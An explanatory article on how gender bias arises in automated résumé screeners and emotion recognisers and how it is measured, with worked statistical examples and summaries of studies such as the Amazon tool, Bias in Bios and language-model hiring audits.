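# Gender bias in automated résumé screening and emotion recognition

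## What do these systems do, and when is a gender gap a bias?

Automated résumé screening software scores or ranks job applications, and employers use the results to help decide whom to interview. Emotion recognition software assigns emotion categories, such as anger or joy, or emotion scores to a face, a voice or a text. In both cases, developers fit a statistical model to many past examples and then apply it to new people.

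Employers use both technologies in hiring, and the same applicant can go through both. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) maps commercial tools to stages of the hiring process. It places résumé parsing and matching at screening, and software that analyses words, facial expressions and vocal characteristics in video interviews at a later stage.

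A gender gap is a measured difference between a system's results for women and for men, and it is a bias if it is unjustified under a stated standard. If a résumé screener advances half of the men and a third of the women, people who hold different standards can disagree about whether that gap is a bias, even if they agree on the numbers. Much of the dispute over these systems comes from such differences in standards.

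### One application, from upload to rejection

Suppose a woman uploads her résumé for an accounting job. A parser, a program that turns a document into a structured record, picks out her employers, dates, degrees and skills. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), which compares language models with a hiring model in commercial use, describes a parser that masks personal information, puts every résumé into one format and produces a clean list of skills. With her name masked, a women's college, a hobby or a style of writing can still act as a proxy, a feature that reveals gender without stating it.

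The system then scores each applicant. In the older design, developers train a model on examples that each carry a training label, the answer the model should learn to reproduce (here, "good candidate" or "not"). *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to show in unusual detail how one vendor, pymetrics, does this. Its applicants play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. The input is gameplay rather than a résumé, but the later steps are much the same. For each client, pymetrics used at least 50 current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. A high score therefore means an applicant resembles the people the employer has already hired.

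Newer screeners use language models, programs trained on large bodies of text to predict which words come next. A base model has had only that training. An instruction-tuned model has also had post-training, in which developers train it to follow instructions and suit human preferences. An employer can give an instruction-tuned model a job description and a résumé and ask for a rating out of ten.

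Another method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The software computes one embedding for the job post and one for each résumé, then ranks the résumés by how close their embeddings are to the job post's. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (2025) studies a pipeline of this kind, designed after interviews with several corporations that use language models in hiring. An embedding model retrieves the best-matching résumés, and a language model then summarises them. Gender can affect the ranking or the wording of the summary that a recruiter reads.

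Then the employer or vendor applies a cut-off. Pymetrics scored applications from 0 to 1 and labelled those below 0.5 "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications got this label. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so at that rate about a thousand would fall below the cut-off. Bommasani and colleagues treat the label as equivalent to rejection, since nobody could read that many applications by hand. Some pymetrics clients preferred three colour-coded tiers or five bands instead. A low score does the most harm where there are the most applications. Earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues cite found that, where there were fewer, applicants ranked in the bottom half still reached the shortlist between 18% and 31% of the time.

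British evidence is similar. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. According to its report *Recruitment rewired* (2026), many employers that automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions made without meaningful human involvement. These employers volunteered, so we cannot infer how common the practice is across the country. They most often used automation to filter candidates at an early stage (National Technology News, *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*).

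### How many employers screen this way

*The State of AI in HR 2026*, a December 2025 survey of 1,908 human resources (HR) professionals by SHRM, the American HR association, found that 27% of US organizations use AI in recruiting and 39% use it somewhere in HR. Recruiting here includes writing job postings and scheduling interviews as well as screening and matching résumés, so the share that screens with AI is probably lower than 27%. The share of applicants screened by AI may well be higher, because large employers receive more applications and are more likely to use AI. Among organizations with 5,000 or more employees, 60% use it in HR.

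Other estimates are far higher. Resume Genius, which sells résumé-writing tools, surveyed 1,500 US hiring managers and hiring team members in 2026. It reports that 87% use AI in at least one part of recruitment and 58% use it to screen résumés. MyPerfectResume, which also sells résumé-writing tools, surveyed 1,000 US human resources employees in March 2026 for *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, and 73% said their employer uses AI in hiring decisions. Bommasani and colleagues, citing an earlier publication, write that over 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants.

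These numbers measure different things. SHRM reports on organizations, while Resume Genius counts individual hiring managers, and one large company has many of those. "Algorithm" can also cover a plain keyword filter that few people in HR would call AI. For AI in recruiting, SHRM's figure is the safest of the four, since its question was about the organization and the association does not sell résumés. A few vendors serve many employers, so a gender gap in one product can recur across many workplaces. As of May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms.

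Employers have a practical reason to filter applicants. Companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026). In Britain, the *Resourcing and talent planning report 2026* (Hogarth and McCartney, 2026) found that 58% of employers had seen more applications from unsuitable candidates, while 33% had seen more from suitable ones.

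### From a face, voice or text to an emotion

Developers train an emotion recogniser to reproduce the emotion labels on a collection of photographs, recordings or sentences. The labels come from annotators, actors or the person concerned. These sources can disagree, so the "correct" answer is open to dispute. Given a new photograph, the software locates the face, converts it into numbers, computes a score for each emotion and returns the emotion with the highest score, such as "angry". For voice recordings, the numbers describe features such as pitch and loudness. For text, they often come from an embedding.

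An error at any step carries into later steps. *Facial Recognition*, a case study from Stanford's Gendered Innovations project, classes emotion as a facial attribute, like age or the presence of a beard, and notes that if the software does not find the face, all later steps fail. The training examples matter as much, since models trained on mature adults do poorly on young people.

Developers sometimes use gender in emotion recognition on purpose. In 2013 a European project built an emotion recogniser that combined sound and video, and adding a component that identified gender raised its accuracy from 77.4% to 81.5%. Removing gender to make a recogniser fairer may therefore make it less accurate.

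A screener harms people by withholding an opportunity, while a recogniser harms them by misdescribing them, which is an insult or an annoyance until somebody acts on it. If a video-interview tool marks a woman's neutral face as angry and the employer ranks candidates partly on that mark, she loses an interview because of the error. The Gender Equity Policy Institute's *How AI Fails Women* (2026) likewise lists being misclassified and being denied opportunity as separate harms. The two systems also differ in a way that matters for remedies. Interviews are scarce, so a screener that favours one gender takes places from the other, whereas a developer can make a recogniser more accurate for women without making it less accurate for men.

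### Three standards of fairness

One standard requires identical treatment, so two applications that differ only in the applicant's gender should get the same result. Another requires equal selection rates, meaning that the system recommends or advances the same share of women's applications as men's. The last requires equal error rates, meaning that the system makes each kind of mistake as often for women as for men.

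An invented example shows how they come apart. A hundred women and a hundred men apply for a job that 30 of the women and 50 of the men could do well. The employer tries three screeners:

| Screener | Women advanced | Men advanced | Able applicants rejected (women / men) | Unable applicants advanced (women / men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores gender, equally accurate for both | 38 | 50 | 20% / 20% | 20% / 20% |
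| Lower cut-off for women | 50 | 50 | 10% / 20% | 33% / 20% |
| Ignores gender, marks down career breaks | 28 | 50 | 40% / 20% | 14% / 20% |

The equally accurate screener gives identical applications the same result and has the same error rates for women and men, yet it advances 12 fewer women than men. Lowering the cut-off for women closes that gap but violates the other two standards, because a woman and a man with the same résumé can then get different results, and the error rates are no longer equal. The screener that marks down career breaks passes a test of identical treatment, since changing the name on a résumé doesn't change the result. But career breaks are a proxy for gender, and this screener rejects able women twice as often as able men.

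If a screener does better than chance and the share of able applicants differs between men and women, equal error rates will produce unequal selection rates. The first screener advances 80% of able applicants and 20% of the rest, a difference of 60 points. The share of able applicants is 20 points higher among the men, so their selection rate is 12 points higher (60% of 20). One can dispute the premise that a smaller share of the women are able, particularly if "able" means "similar to current staff".

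Researchers tend to use the standard that their data allow. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* tests for identical treatment by changing the demographic signal in a résumé and checking whether the résumé's summary or ranking changes. Bommasani and colleagues compare selection rates, as US employment guidelines do. Error rates are hard to obtain in hiring, because an employer seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. They are the usual standard for software that analyses faces, because each picture comes with a label. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess gender from a face, and Gendered Innovations gives their error rates as 35% for darker-skinned women and under 1% for lighter-skinned men. The error rate of Microsoft's program for darker-skinned women later fell below 2%.

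One could also require that a given score mean the same thing for everyone. The Gender Equity Policy Institute describes two criminal-justice tools that fail this test because women were rearrested less often than men with the same risk score.

### How studies decide who is a woman

Every such comparison depends on how people were classified as women or men. Experiments on résumé screeners often use first names, putting "Anna" on one copy of a résumé and "Paul" on the other. This measures how the software responds to a name. Names can also suggest race, age and class, so a poorly matched pair changes more than gender. Other experiments state gender explicitly, with a pronoun or a separate line, which is a clearer signal but appears on fewer real résumés. In studies of faces, an annotator or a program often labels each photograph "female" or "male" based on appearance. Data from systems in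 use usually rely on the gender applicants report.

Software that infers gender from appearance is least accurate for transgender and non-binary people. Gendered Innovations describes a 2019 test by Morgan Scheuerman and colleagues, who ran 2,450 Instagram pictures through four commercial services and compared the results with the gender hashtag each person had used. The services were right for 98.3% of the women and 97.6% of the men who were not transgender, but for only 87.3% of transgender women and 70.5% of transgender men. They were wrong about everyone who used an agender, genderqueer or non-binary tag, because none of these was a possible output. The services may have improved since, but a study that uses such software to label faces by gender will include whatever errors remain.

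Asking people to report their own gender respects their account of it but leaves large gaps in the data. Among the 3.4 million pymetrics applicants, 28.3% gave their gender as male, 19.5% as female and 0.07% as "other". The field is empty for 52%, in part because each employer decided whether pymetrics could ask. The "other" group is roughly 2,400 people, or fewer than two applications per position. That might be enough for a single pooled comparison, but it is far too few to examine positions one by one. When Bommasani and colleagues analyzed race by position, they required at least 30 applicants who had reported theirs. A transgender woman who ticked "female" is counted in the 19.5%, so these categories can't show whether the software treated her differently from the other women.

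## How is a gender gap measured?

Researchers with an employer's records can compare the selection rates of women and men. Those with only the software can submit the same application under a woman's name and a man's. Researchers studying emotion recognition can compare how often the system's output differs from the emotion labels for women and for men.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

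A group's selection rate is the share of its applications that the screener advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 400 men and 400 women apply for job A, and the screener advances 200 of the men (50%) and 120 of the women (30%). The women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6.

The usual warning threshold for the ratio of selection rates is 0.8. The EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, set it in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under this four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms" or if the employer discouraged women from applying. A larger gap may not count if it is based on few applicants or if a recruitment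 drive brought in women who are unlike the usual female applicants. The EEOC is moving to rescind the guidelines, and its agenda lists an effective date of January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but the ratio can still be computed regardless of its legal standing.

A low ratio can also be luck, and the usual check is the two-proportion z-test. It compares the difference between two selection rates with the difference that chance alone would typically produce:

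z = (men's rate − women's rate) ÷ √[ p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/w) ]

Here m and w are the numbers of men and women who applied, and p is the overall selection rate. In job A, p is 320 out of 800, or 0.4. The square root comes to about 0.035, so z is 0.20 ÷ 0.035, or about 5.8. If the screener had no tendency to favour either gender, z would fall outside −1.96 to 1.96 only 5% of the time, and a value of 5.8 would almost never occur. Bommasani and colleagues report adverse impact only where the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

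Suppose only ten men and ten women apply, and the screener selects five men and three women. The ratio is still 0.6, but z is only 0.9, a difference that chance could easily explain. At selection rates of 50% and 30%, z reaches 1.96 with about 47 applicants of each gender. When an employer's numbers are too small, the EEOC allows evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere.

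The impact ratio can mislead when software passes nearly everyone or hardly anyone. A screener that passes 98% of men and 90% of women has a ratio of 0.92, well above the threshold, yet it rejects women five times as often as men. One that passes 2% of men and 1% of women has a ratio of 0.5, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. A study should therefore report both selection rates along with the ratio. It should also report the screener's cut-off, because moving it can change the ratio.

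### How pooling can hide a gap or create one

Suppose the same vendor also screens applicants for job B, where the figures are reversed and the screener selects 50% of the women and 30% of the men. Combining the results for the two jobs will show no gap.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | z (absolute value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 120 of 400 (30%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 0.6, favouring men | 5.8 |
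| Job B | 200 of 400 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.6, favouring women | 5.8 |
| A and B pooled | 320 of 800 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Job C | 30 of 300 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Job D | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 1.0 | 0 |
| C and D pooled | 80 of 400 (20%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 0.5, favouring men | 6.2 |

Bommasani and colleagues point out that a vendor could recommend only men as doctors and only women as nurses and still select men and women at the same overall rate. They argue that anyone auditing a vendor should test each position separately, because the US guidelines are meant to catch discrimination by a single employer. When they did this with the pymetrics data, they found racial gaps that did not appear in the pooled figures.

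Jobs C and D show the opposite error. Neither job has a gap, but most of the women applied for job C, which is hard to get, so the pooled figures show a large gap in favour of men. The screener is not at fault, but there may still be a problem elsewhere, for instance if job advertisements steer women towards job C.

Biases at different stages of hiring can cancel out in the same way. If a screener favours men and the interviewers favour women, the final hires may be balanced. Under the EEOC's guidelines, the enforcement agencies will usually not examine the separate steps in such a case. That may be a sensible use of an agency's time, but a researcher studying the software has to look at the screening step by itself.

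Splitting the data has a price, since each position has fewer applicants than the whole and the researcher must run many more tests.

### From fictitious applicants to paired audits

Even a correct ratio for a single job does not show why the rates differ. The men may have had more experience, or the women better degrees. Researchers can try to compare only women and men with similar records, but two people who look alike in a survey may look quite different to an employer, who sees details in their applications that the researchers don't have.

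Occasionally a change in hiring practice creates a natural experiment. Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse, for example, compared how women fared at orchestra auditions before and after orchestras made them blind. Such cases are rare, so other researchers hired pairs of actors, matched them on traits such as height, age and manner of dress, and sent them to real job interviews. But no two people are identical, and the actors knew the study's purpose, which could change how they behaved.

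*Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) avoided both problems by sending résumés instead of people. This method, called a correspondence experiment, had been used by British researchers since at least 1970. The study tested for racial bias, but the design works equally well for gender. Bertrand and Mullainathan took real résumés from job sites, removed the names and contact details, and replaced Boston schools and employers with Chicago ones, and vice versa, so that no résumé belonged to a real person. For most job advertisements, they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés, then randomly gave one of each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each combination of race, sex, city and résumé quality had its own voicemail number, so they could tell whom an employer was calling back.

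Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, only they can explain the difference of 3.2 percentage points. The study is less informative about gender, because nearly all the résumés for administrative jobs had women's names. In sales jobs, where the résumés included both men's and women's names, women received slightly more callbacks, but the difference was not statistically significant.

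Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, used the method to compare companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 Fortune 500 firms, sampling up to 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days, and on average they were equally likely to contact women and men. But this average hid large differences between firms, much as the pooled figures did for jobs A and B. The gender gap's standard deviation across firms was 2.7 percentage points, with some firms favouring men and others women. Clothing stores tended to favour women, and wholesalers of durable goods men.

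The gaps varied little with the outside company that powered a firm's hiring website, so Kline and colleagues infer that screening algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between firms.

A paired audit of software uses the same method but tests a program instead of an employer. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, took about 6,000 US job postings and built four sets of candidate profiles for each. Within a set, the education, work history and age stayed the same while the name changed to suggest a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman or a white man. They asked each language model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to each candidate separately. Comparing women and men of the same race gave 48,048 gender pairs per model.

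No field experiment with human employers has tested nearly that many gender pairs for a single decision-maker. However, audits like this test the model used in a screener, not the finished product, which may behave differently. The model received the firm, job title, location and posting date, but no job description and none of an employer's own instructions or cut-offs.

### Counting the pairs that disagree

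Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of identical applications, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and gets these results:

| | Man advanced | Man rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Woman advanced** | 400 pairs | 60 pairs |
| **Woman rejected** | 30 pairs | 510 pairs |

In 910 pairs the software treated both applicants alike, so those pairs provide no evidence of which gender it favours. In the other 90, called discordant pairs, only one applicant advanced: the woman in 60 and the man in 30. The callback gap is (60 − 30) ÷ 1,000, or 3 percentage points in favour of women.

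McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. If the software favoured neither gender, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, and about 45 would go each way. With b pairs that advance only the woman and c that advance only the man, the version that Gao and colleagues use is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

That comes to 29² ÷ 90, or about 9.3. The threshold for significance at the 5% level is 3.84, and chance would produce a value this high only about twice in a thousand audits.

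Without the pairing, these would be 1,000 women and 1,000 unrelated men. The software advanced 460 of the women and 430 of the men. The impact ratio is 0.93, well above four-fifths, and z is only 1.35, so neither measure indicates bias. The z-test has to allow for the possibility that the women happened to be better candidates, which a paired audit rules out. Prasanna Tambe and colleagues seem to have had this problem when they studied how language models evaluate job candidates. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that their impact ratios were too imprecise to support strong conclusions, so they changed only the names and pronouns in résumés and interview transcripts and compared the results.

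Bertrand and Mullainathan similarly compared how White and Black applicants fared for each job advertisement. Of the 1,323 advertisements, 1,166 produced equal treatment, nearly always because nobody got a call. White applicants did better in 111 of the rest and Black applicants in 46. Most of a large experiment can therefore contribute nothing to the estimate of which group is favoured. An audit has the same weakness when the software accepts almost everyone.

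The number of discordant pairs also matters. If the system had advanced only the woman in 45 pairs and only the man in another 45, the callback gap would be zero, yet the name would have decided the outcome in 9% of pairs. That fails the standard of identical treatment. Before attributing a difference to the name, though, the auditor should submit some applications twice without changing anything, because many language models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently the second time. Gao and colleagues used the setting that always picks the most probable word, which is meant to remove this noise.

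McNemar's test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Four pairs for the same job posting are not, because whatever made the model favour the woman in one may do so in the others. Gao and colleagues therefore drew 6,006 postings at random from their list, allowing repeats, and recalculated the gap. They did this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the margin of error. The adjustment made little difference to their results. It would matter a great deal in an audit that ran a handful of résumés thousands of times, because the gap would be measured precisely for those résumés but might not hold for others.

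### Errors in emotion recognition

Researchers can compare an emotion recogniser's output with the emotion labels. Suppose a program classifies 1,000 photographs of women and 1,000 of men, and 200 faces in each group are labelled "angry".

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Angry faces detected, of 200 (true-positive rate) | 100 (50%) | 140 (70%) |
| Other faces called angry, of 800 (false-positive rate) | 40 (5%) | 80 (10%) |
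| All faces called angry, of 1,000 (positive predictions) | 140 (14%) | 220 (22%) |
| Faces classified correctly, of 1,000 (accuracy) | 860 (86%) | 860 (86%) |

The program misses half of the angry women but only 30% of the angry men, and it wrongly calls men angry twice as often as women. A company that published only the program's accuracy could still state truthfully that it works equally well for women and men.

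Researchers have a name for each comparison. Equal opportunity requires equal true-positive rates, which here differ by 20 points. Equalised odds requires equal false-positive rates as well, and these differ by 5 points. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the program to call the same share of each group angry, and those shares differ by 8 points. All three gaps are larger than chance would likely produce.

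Demographic parity makes sense here only because both groups contain the same number of angry faces. Otherwise even a perfect program would violate it.

Which gender the emotion recognition program favours depends on how its output is used. If an employer marks down candidates who look angry in a video interview, the 80 men wrongly called angry suffer most. If a company uses the program to spot upset customers and help them first, the 100 angry women it missed are worse off. This ambiguity rarely arises in résumé screening, where it is nearly always better for a candidate to advance.

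Most emotion recognisers choose among several emotions. *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller, 2026) describes the usual way to handle this, which is to take one emotion at a time and treat the rest as "other". With six emotions and three measures, this gives 18 gender gaps, and some may favour women while others favour men.

Ogunnubi and colleagues criticise these measures for examining one characteristic at a time. For example, an error that mostly affects older women may not show up in the averages for women and for older people. The measures also count only the program's final choice. Suppose the program rates one angry voice as 45% likely to be angry and a second angry voice as 5% likely, and chooses a different emotion both times. Each counts as one miss, although the second error is far worse.

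Their alternative is to train a small second model to predict the recogniser's error on each recording from features of the speech and the speaker's sex, age, race and ethnicity. The model's weight on sex is the measure of gender bias. They tested this on artificial data to which they had added known biases. Their measure had a correlation of 0.82 with the size of those biases, against 0.59 for equal opportunity. The plain false-positive rate did nearly as well, with a correlation of 0.79 in absolute value, and it tied with their measure when they compared rankings instead. This small advantage is a weak reason to give up the false-positive rate, which is easy to understand.

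All of these measures are calculated as if the emotion labels were correct. If annotators tend to see anger in women's neutral faces, a program that learns to do the same will score well, and its error rates will show no gender gap.

### What else a name reveals

Names also suggest race, age and class, so an auditor can mistake the software's reaction to one of these for a reaction to gender. For example, if the software prefers "Liam" to "Gertrude", it may have reacted to age.

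Bertrand and Mullainathan checked what their names signalled more carefully than many who have since used their method. They chose first names from the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, collecting 30 answers per name. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the records but which many people did not recognise as such. To check whether the names were really a signal of class, they used birth records to see how much education the mothers of children with each name had. The mothers' education had little to do with how many callbacks a name received.

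Gender audits can similarly compare women's and men's names that were popular in the same years and among similar families, using many names so that no single unusual one determines the result. Gao and colleagues drew their names from lists and compared women only with men of the same race. Kline and colleagues used graduation dates to signal whether an applicant was over 40, which leaves less reason to guess age from the name.

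Bertrand and Mullainathan worried that some employers would not notice the name on a résumé, which would make the measured gap too small. Software can have the same problem if a parser masks names before the résumé reaches the model. An audit that changes only the name will then find a gap of zero, regardless of how the model scores a women's college or a career break. Such an audit measures only the effect of the name, but real women's résumés may differ from men's in other ways.

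### One candidate at a time, or two

Some audits show the software one applicant at a time, while others make it choose between a woman and a man with the same qualifications. The results are not comparable, because the same small difference in scores can produce no gap in the first kind of audit and a large one in the second. For example, a screener might rate every woman 7.01 out of ten and every equally qualified man 7.00. If it rates applicants separately and the cut-off is 6, both always advance and the callback gap is zero. If it has to choose between them, it picks the woman every time, and an auditor could accurately report that it prefers women in 100% of cases.

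Forced choice is useful for detecting a slight preference, but the percentage it produces is a poor measure of how strong that preference is. The yes-or-no figure is not necessarily more realistic, because an employer with one interview slot and two equal candidates has to choose, and when thousands of applicants are near a cut-off, a tiny difference in scores can decide many cases. An auditor who uses forced choice should show each pair in both orders, because the software may favor whichever candidate comes first.

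### Many tests at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no gap. If the software favours neither gender for any of 1,000 positions, testing each position should still produce about 50 significant results, roughly 25 in each direction.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 14 models, each result must have a probability of less than 0.36% of arising by chance. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, one model, Gemma-4-31B, showed a gap of 0.18 percentage points favouring women, which was significant at the 5% level but not after correction. Even if that gap is real, it amounts to about one application in 550. A test with 48,048 pairs can detect differences too small to matter much.

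With hundreds of positions, the Bonferroni correction is so strict that it would miss most real gaps. Bommasani and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of reported results. It ranks the results from least to most easily explained by chance and sets a looser limit for each successive result. With 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.005% for the first result and 0.5% for the hundredth. The researcher reports the last result that meets its own limit and every result above it.

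Correcting for multiple tests can change how much adverse impact a study finds. In the positions that Bommasani and colleagues tested, the share showing adverse impact against Hispanic applicants fell from 6.1% before correction to 0.8% after. For Black applicants, it fell from 17.6% to 10.6%. They add that the uncorrected figures may be just as relevant to enforcement, because a regulator can choose to investigate one employer and would then run only one test.

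A strict correction also misses real discrimination. Kline and colleagues had good evidence that some firms favour men and others favour women. Yet when they limited false alarms to 5%, they could name only one firm that discriminated against men and none that discriminated against women. By a rough calculation, with the roughly 770 applications they sent to the average firm, chance alone would typically shift a firm's gender gap by about 3 points. That is slightly more than the 2.7-point spread between firms, so real gaps at individual firms were hard to distinguish from chance.

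### Real applicants are not identical

Data from tools in use come from real decisions about real people, but the women and men who apply for the same job may differ in experience, training or anything else relevant to the work. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, or of how well the pymetrics scores predicted performance. They point out that under US law, a large enough difference in selection rates can be sufficient to begin an investigation without such measures. That difference alone, however, does not show whether the software treats equally good applicants equally.

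One way to adjust for qualifications is to compare women and men with the same degrees and years of experience. This helps if those qualifications matter to the job. But if the software marks down career breaks for no good reason, and more women than men have taken them, comparing only people with the same breaks will remove the gap from the statistics even though women who took breaks still do not get interviews.

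## How did earlier hiring tools learn to prefer men?

Amazon began building software to rate job applicants in 2014 and had disbanded the team by early 2017. Reuters first reported the project in October 2018 in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which cited five anonymous sources who knew the project.

Amazon's team in Edinburgh grew to about a dozen people and built 500 models, each for a specific job function and location. The software gave candidates one to five stars. The team trained the models on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men, and each model tracked some 50,000 terms. The models gave little weight to skills that were common across IT applicants, such as writing various kinds of code. One source said they instead favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

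By 2015 Amazon had noticed that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers edited the models to treat these terms as neutral, but the sources said the models could still sort candidates in other discriminatory ways.

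Bias was not the only problem. The software often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random.

It is still unclear whether the tool affected anyone. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used it "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. The article does not report selection rates for women and men or how large the penalty on the word "women's" was. It also does not say what the models learned to predict, for example whether Amazon had hired the applicant, which affects the explanation for the bias.

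### How a model learns gender when nobody records it

Suppose an employer has records of 1,000 equally qualified applicants, 800 men and 200 women. Its managers hired 25% of the men and 15% of the women. Developers delete the names and the gender field, then train a model to predict from the words on a résumé whether the managers hired the applicant.

The managers hired six of the 40 women whose résumés included the word "women's" (15%) and 224 of the other 960 applicants (23%). Because the word predicts rejection, training gives it a negative weight, which lowers the score of any résumé that contains it. The data don't show whether a word predicts rejection because it signals poor work or because it signals a group the managers held back.

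Now the developers delete "women's" too. Suppose 100 of the women and 100 of the men wrote "volunteered". The managers hired 40 of these 200 people (20%) and 190 of the other 800 (24%), so the model also gives this word a negative weight. The penalty is smaller, and it also affects men who volunteered. One such word reveals little, but a résumé has hundreds of words, and the model adds up their weights.

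*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) cites research by Parasurama and Sedoc, who found that in real résumés women more often used words like "cared" and "volunteered", while men more often used words like "repaired" and "competed". These differences correlated with hiring outcomes.

Dastin attributes the bias to most of the résumés coming from men. In the invented example, that imbalance alone would not cause bias. If the managers had hired 25% of the men and 25% of the women, the word "women's" would not help predict who was hired, even with four male applicants for every woman.

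A shortage of women does matter if developers compare current staff with outsiders, as pymetrics did with gameplay data. If women make up 20% of the staff and 50% of the outsiders, and a fifth of women's résumés contain "women's", the word appears on 4% of staff résumés and 10% of the others. It therefore counts against an applicant even if the managers were completely fair. Goodman made a similar argument for the American Civil Liberties Union in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, writing that software that picks résumés resembling its training set is "virtually guaranteed" to reproduce the existing workforce. That is slightly overstated, since the result depends on how much women's and men's résumés differ, but it fits what Dastin's sources described.

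### Biographies with correct labels

A gender gap can arise even when the training labels don't record hiring decisions. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies in English, covering 28 occupations from professor (118,400 biographies) to rapper (1,406). They removed the opening sentence of each biography, which stated the person's occupation (such as "Nancy Lee is a registered nurse"), and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They represented the text in three ways: as a list of the words present, as an average of word embeddings, and through a neural network that reads the words in order.

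The measure was the true-positive rate, the share of people in an occupation whom the classifier assigns to it. With the word-list method, the classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those it recognised. A recruiter who used it to find surgeons would start with a list even more male than the profession.

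The same pattern held across occupations, with the true-positive rate favouring women more as their share of the occupation rose. One would expect this of a classifier trained for accuracy, because when most surgeons are men, signs that someone is a man are weak evidence that he is a surgeon. Using that evidence can raise the number of correct answers overall while making errors more likely for female surgeons and male nurses.

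De-Arteaga and colleagues tested how much of this came from explicit gender words. In one test, they removed first names, swapped the other gender words, such as "she" for "he", and counted how many predictions changed. In another, they trained the classifiers on biographies without first names, pronouns or titles such as "Mrs".

| How the text is represented | Predictions that changed after the swap | Correlation between women's share of an occupation and the gap, gender words kept | Same correlation, gender words removed |
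|---|---|---|---|
| List of words | 5.5% | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Averaged word embeddings | 12.2% | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 0.82 | 0.74 |

Removing the words narrowed the gaps and left accuracy roughly unchanged, but some occupations still had large gaps. A separate classifier could guess the subject's gender correctly from the remaining text 68% of the time, on a sample where chance would give 50%. The researchers had left in obvious clues such as "husband", "mother" and "women", and the neural network relied more on "women" once the pronouns were gone. A longer list of deletions would have caught these, but too many ordinary words correlate with gender to delete them all.

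The researchers also simulated ten rounds of selection, with the people recognised in each round forming the pool for the next. The minority gender's share kept shrinking. Because no newcomers enter the pool, the simulation shows a direction of change but is not a forecast.

Recognising a surgeon from her biography is different from judging from her résumé whether she is a good one. Women and men in the same occupation may have different specialities, which would make some biographies harder to classify for reasons other than gender. The swap test avoids that problem because the rest of the biography stays the same.

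### Gender in embeddings

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained the neural network without the word "she", then gave it biographies that contained the word. The network put more weight on "she" than one trained with the word did. They attribute this to the word embeddings, which carry information about words absent from the network's training data.

An algorithm derives these embeddings from the words that appear around each word in a large collection of text, so words used in similar contexts end up close together. The usual measure of closeness, cosine similarity, treats each word's list of numbers as an arrow. It is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

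In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a popular word embedding made from Google News articles. They subtracted the numbers for "he" from those for "she", did the same for nine other pairs such as "mother" and "father", and found that the differences largely shared one direction. When they measured occupations along this direction, homemaker, nurse and receptionist were furthest towards "she", and maestro, skipper and protégé were furthest towards "he".

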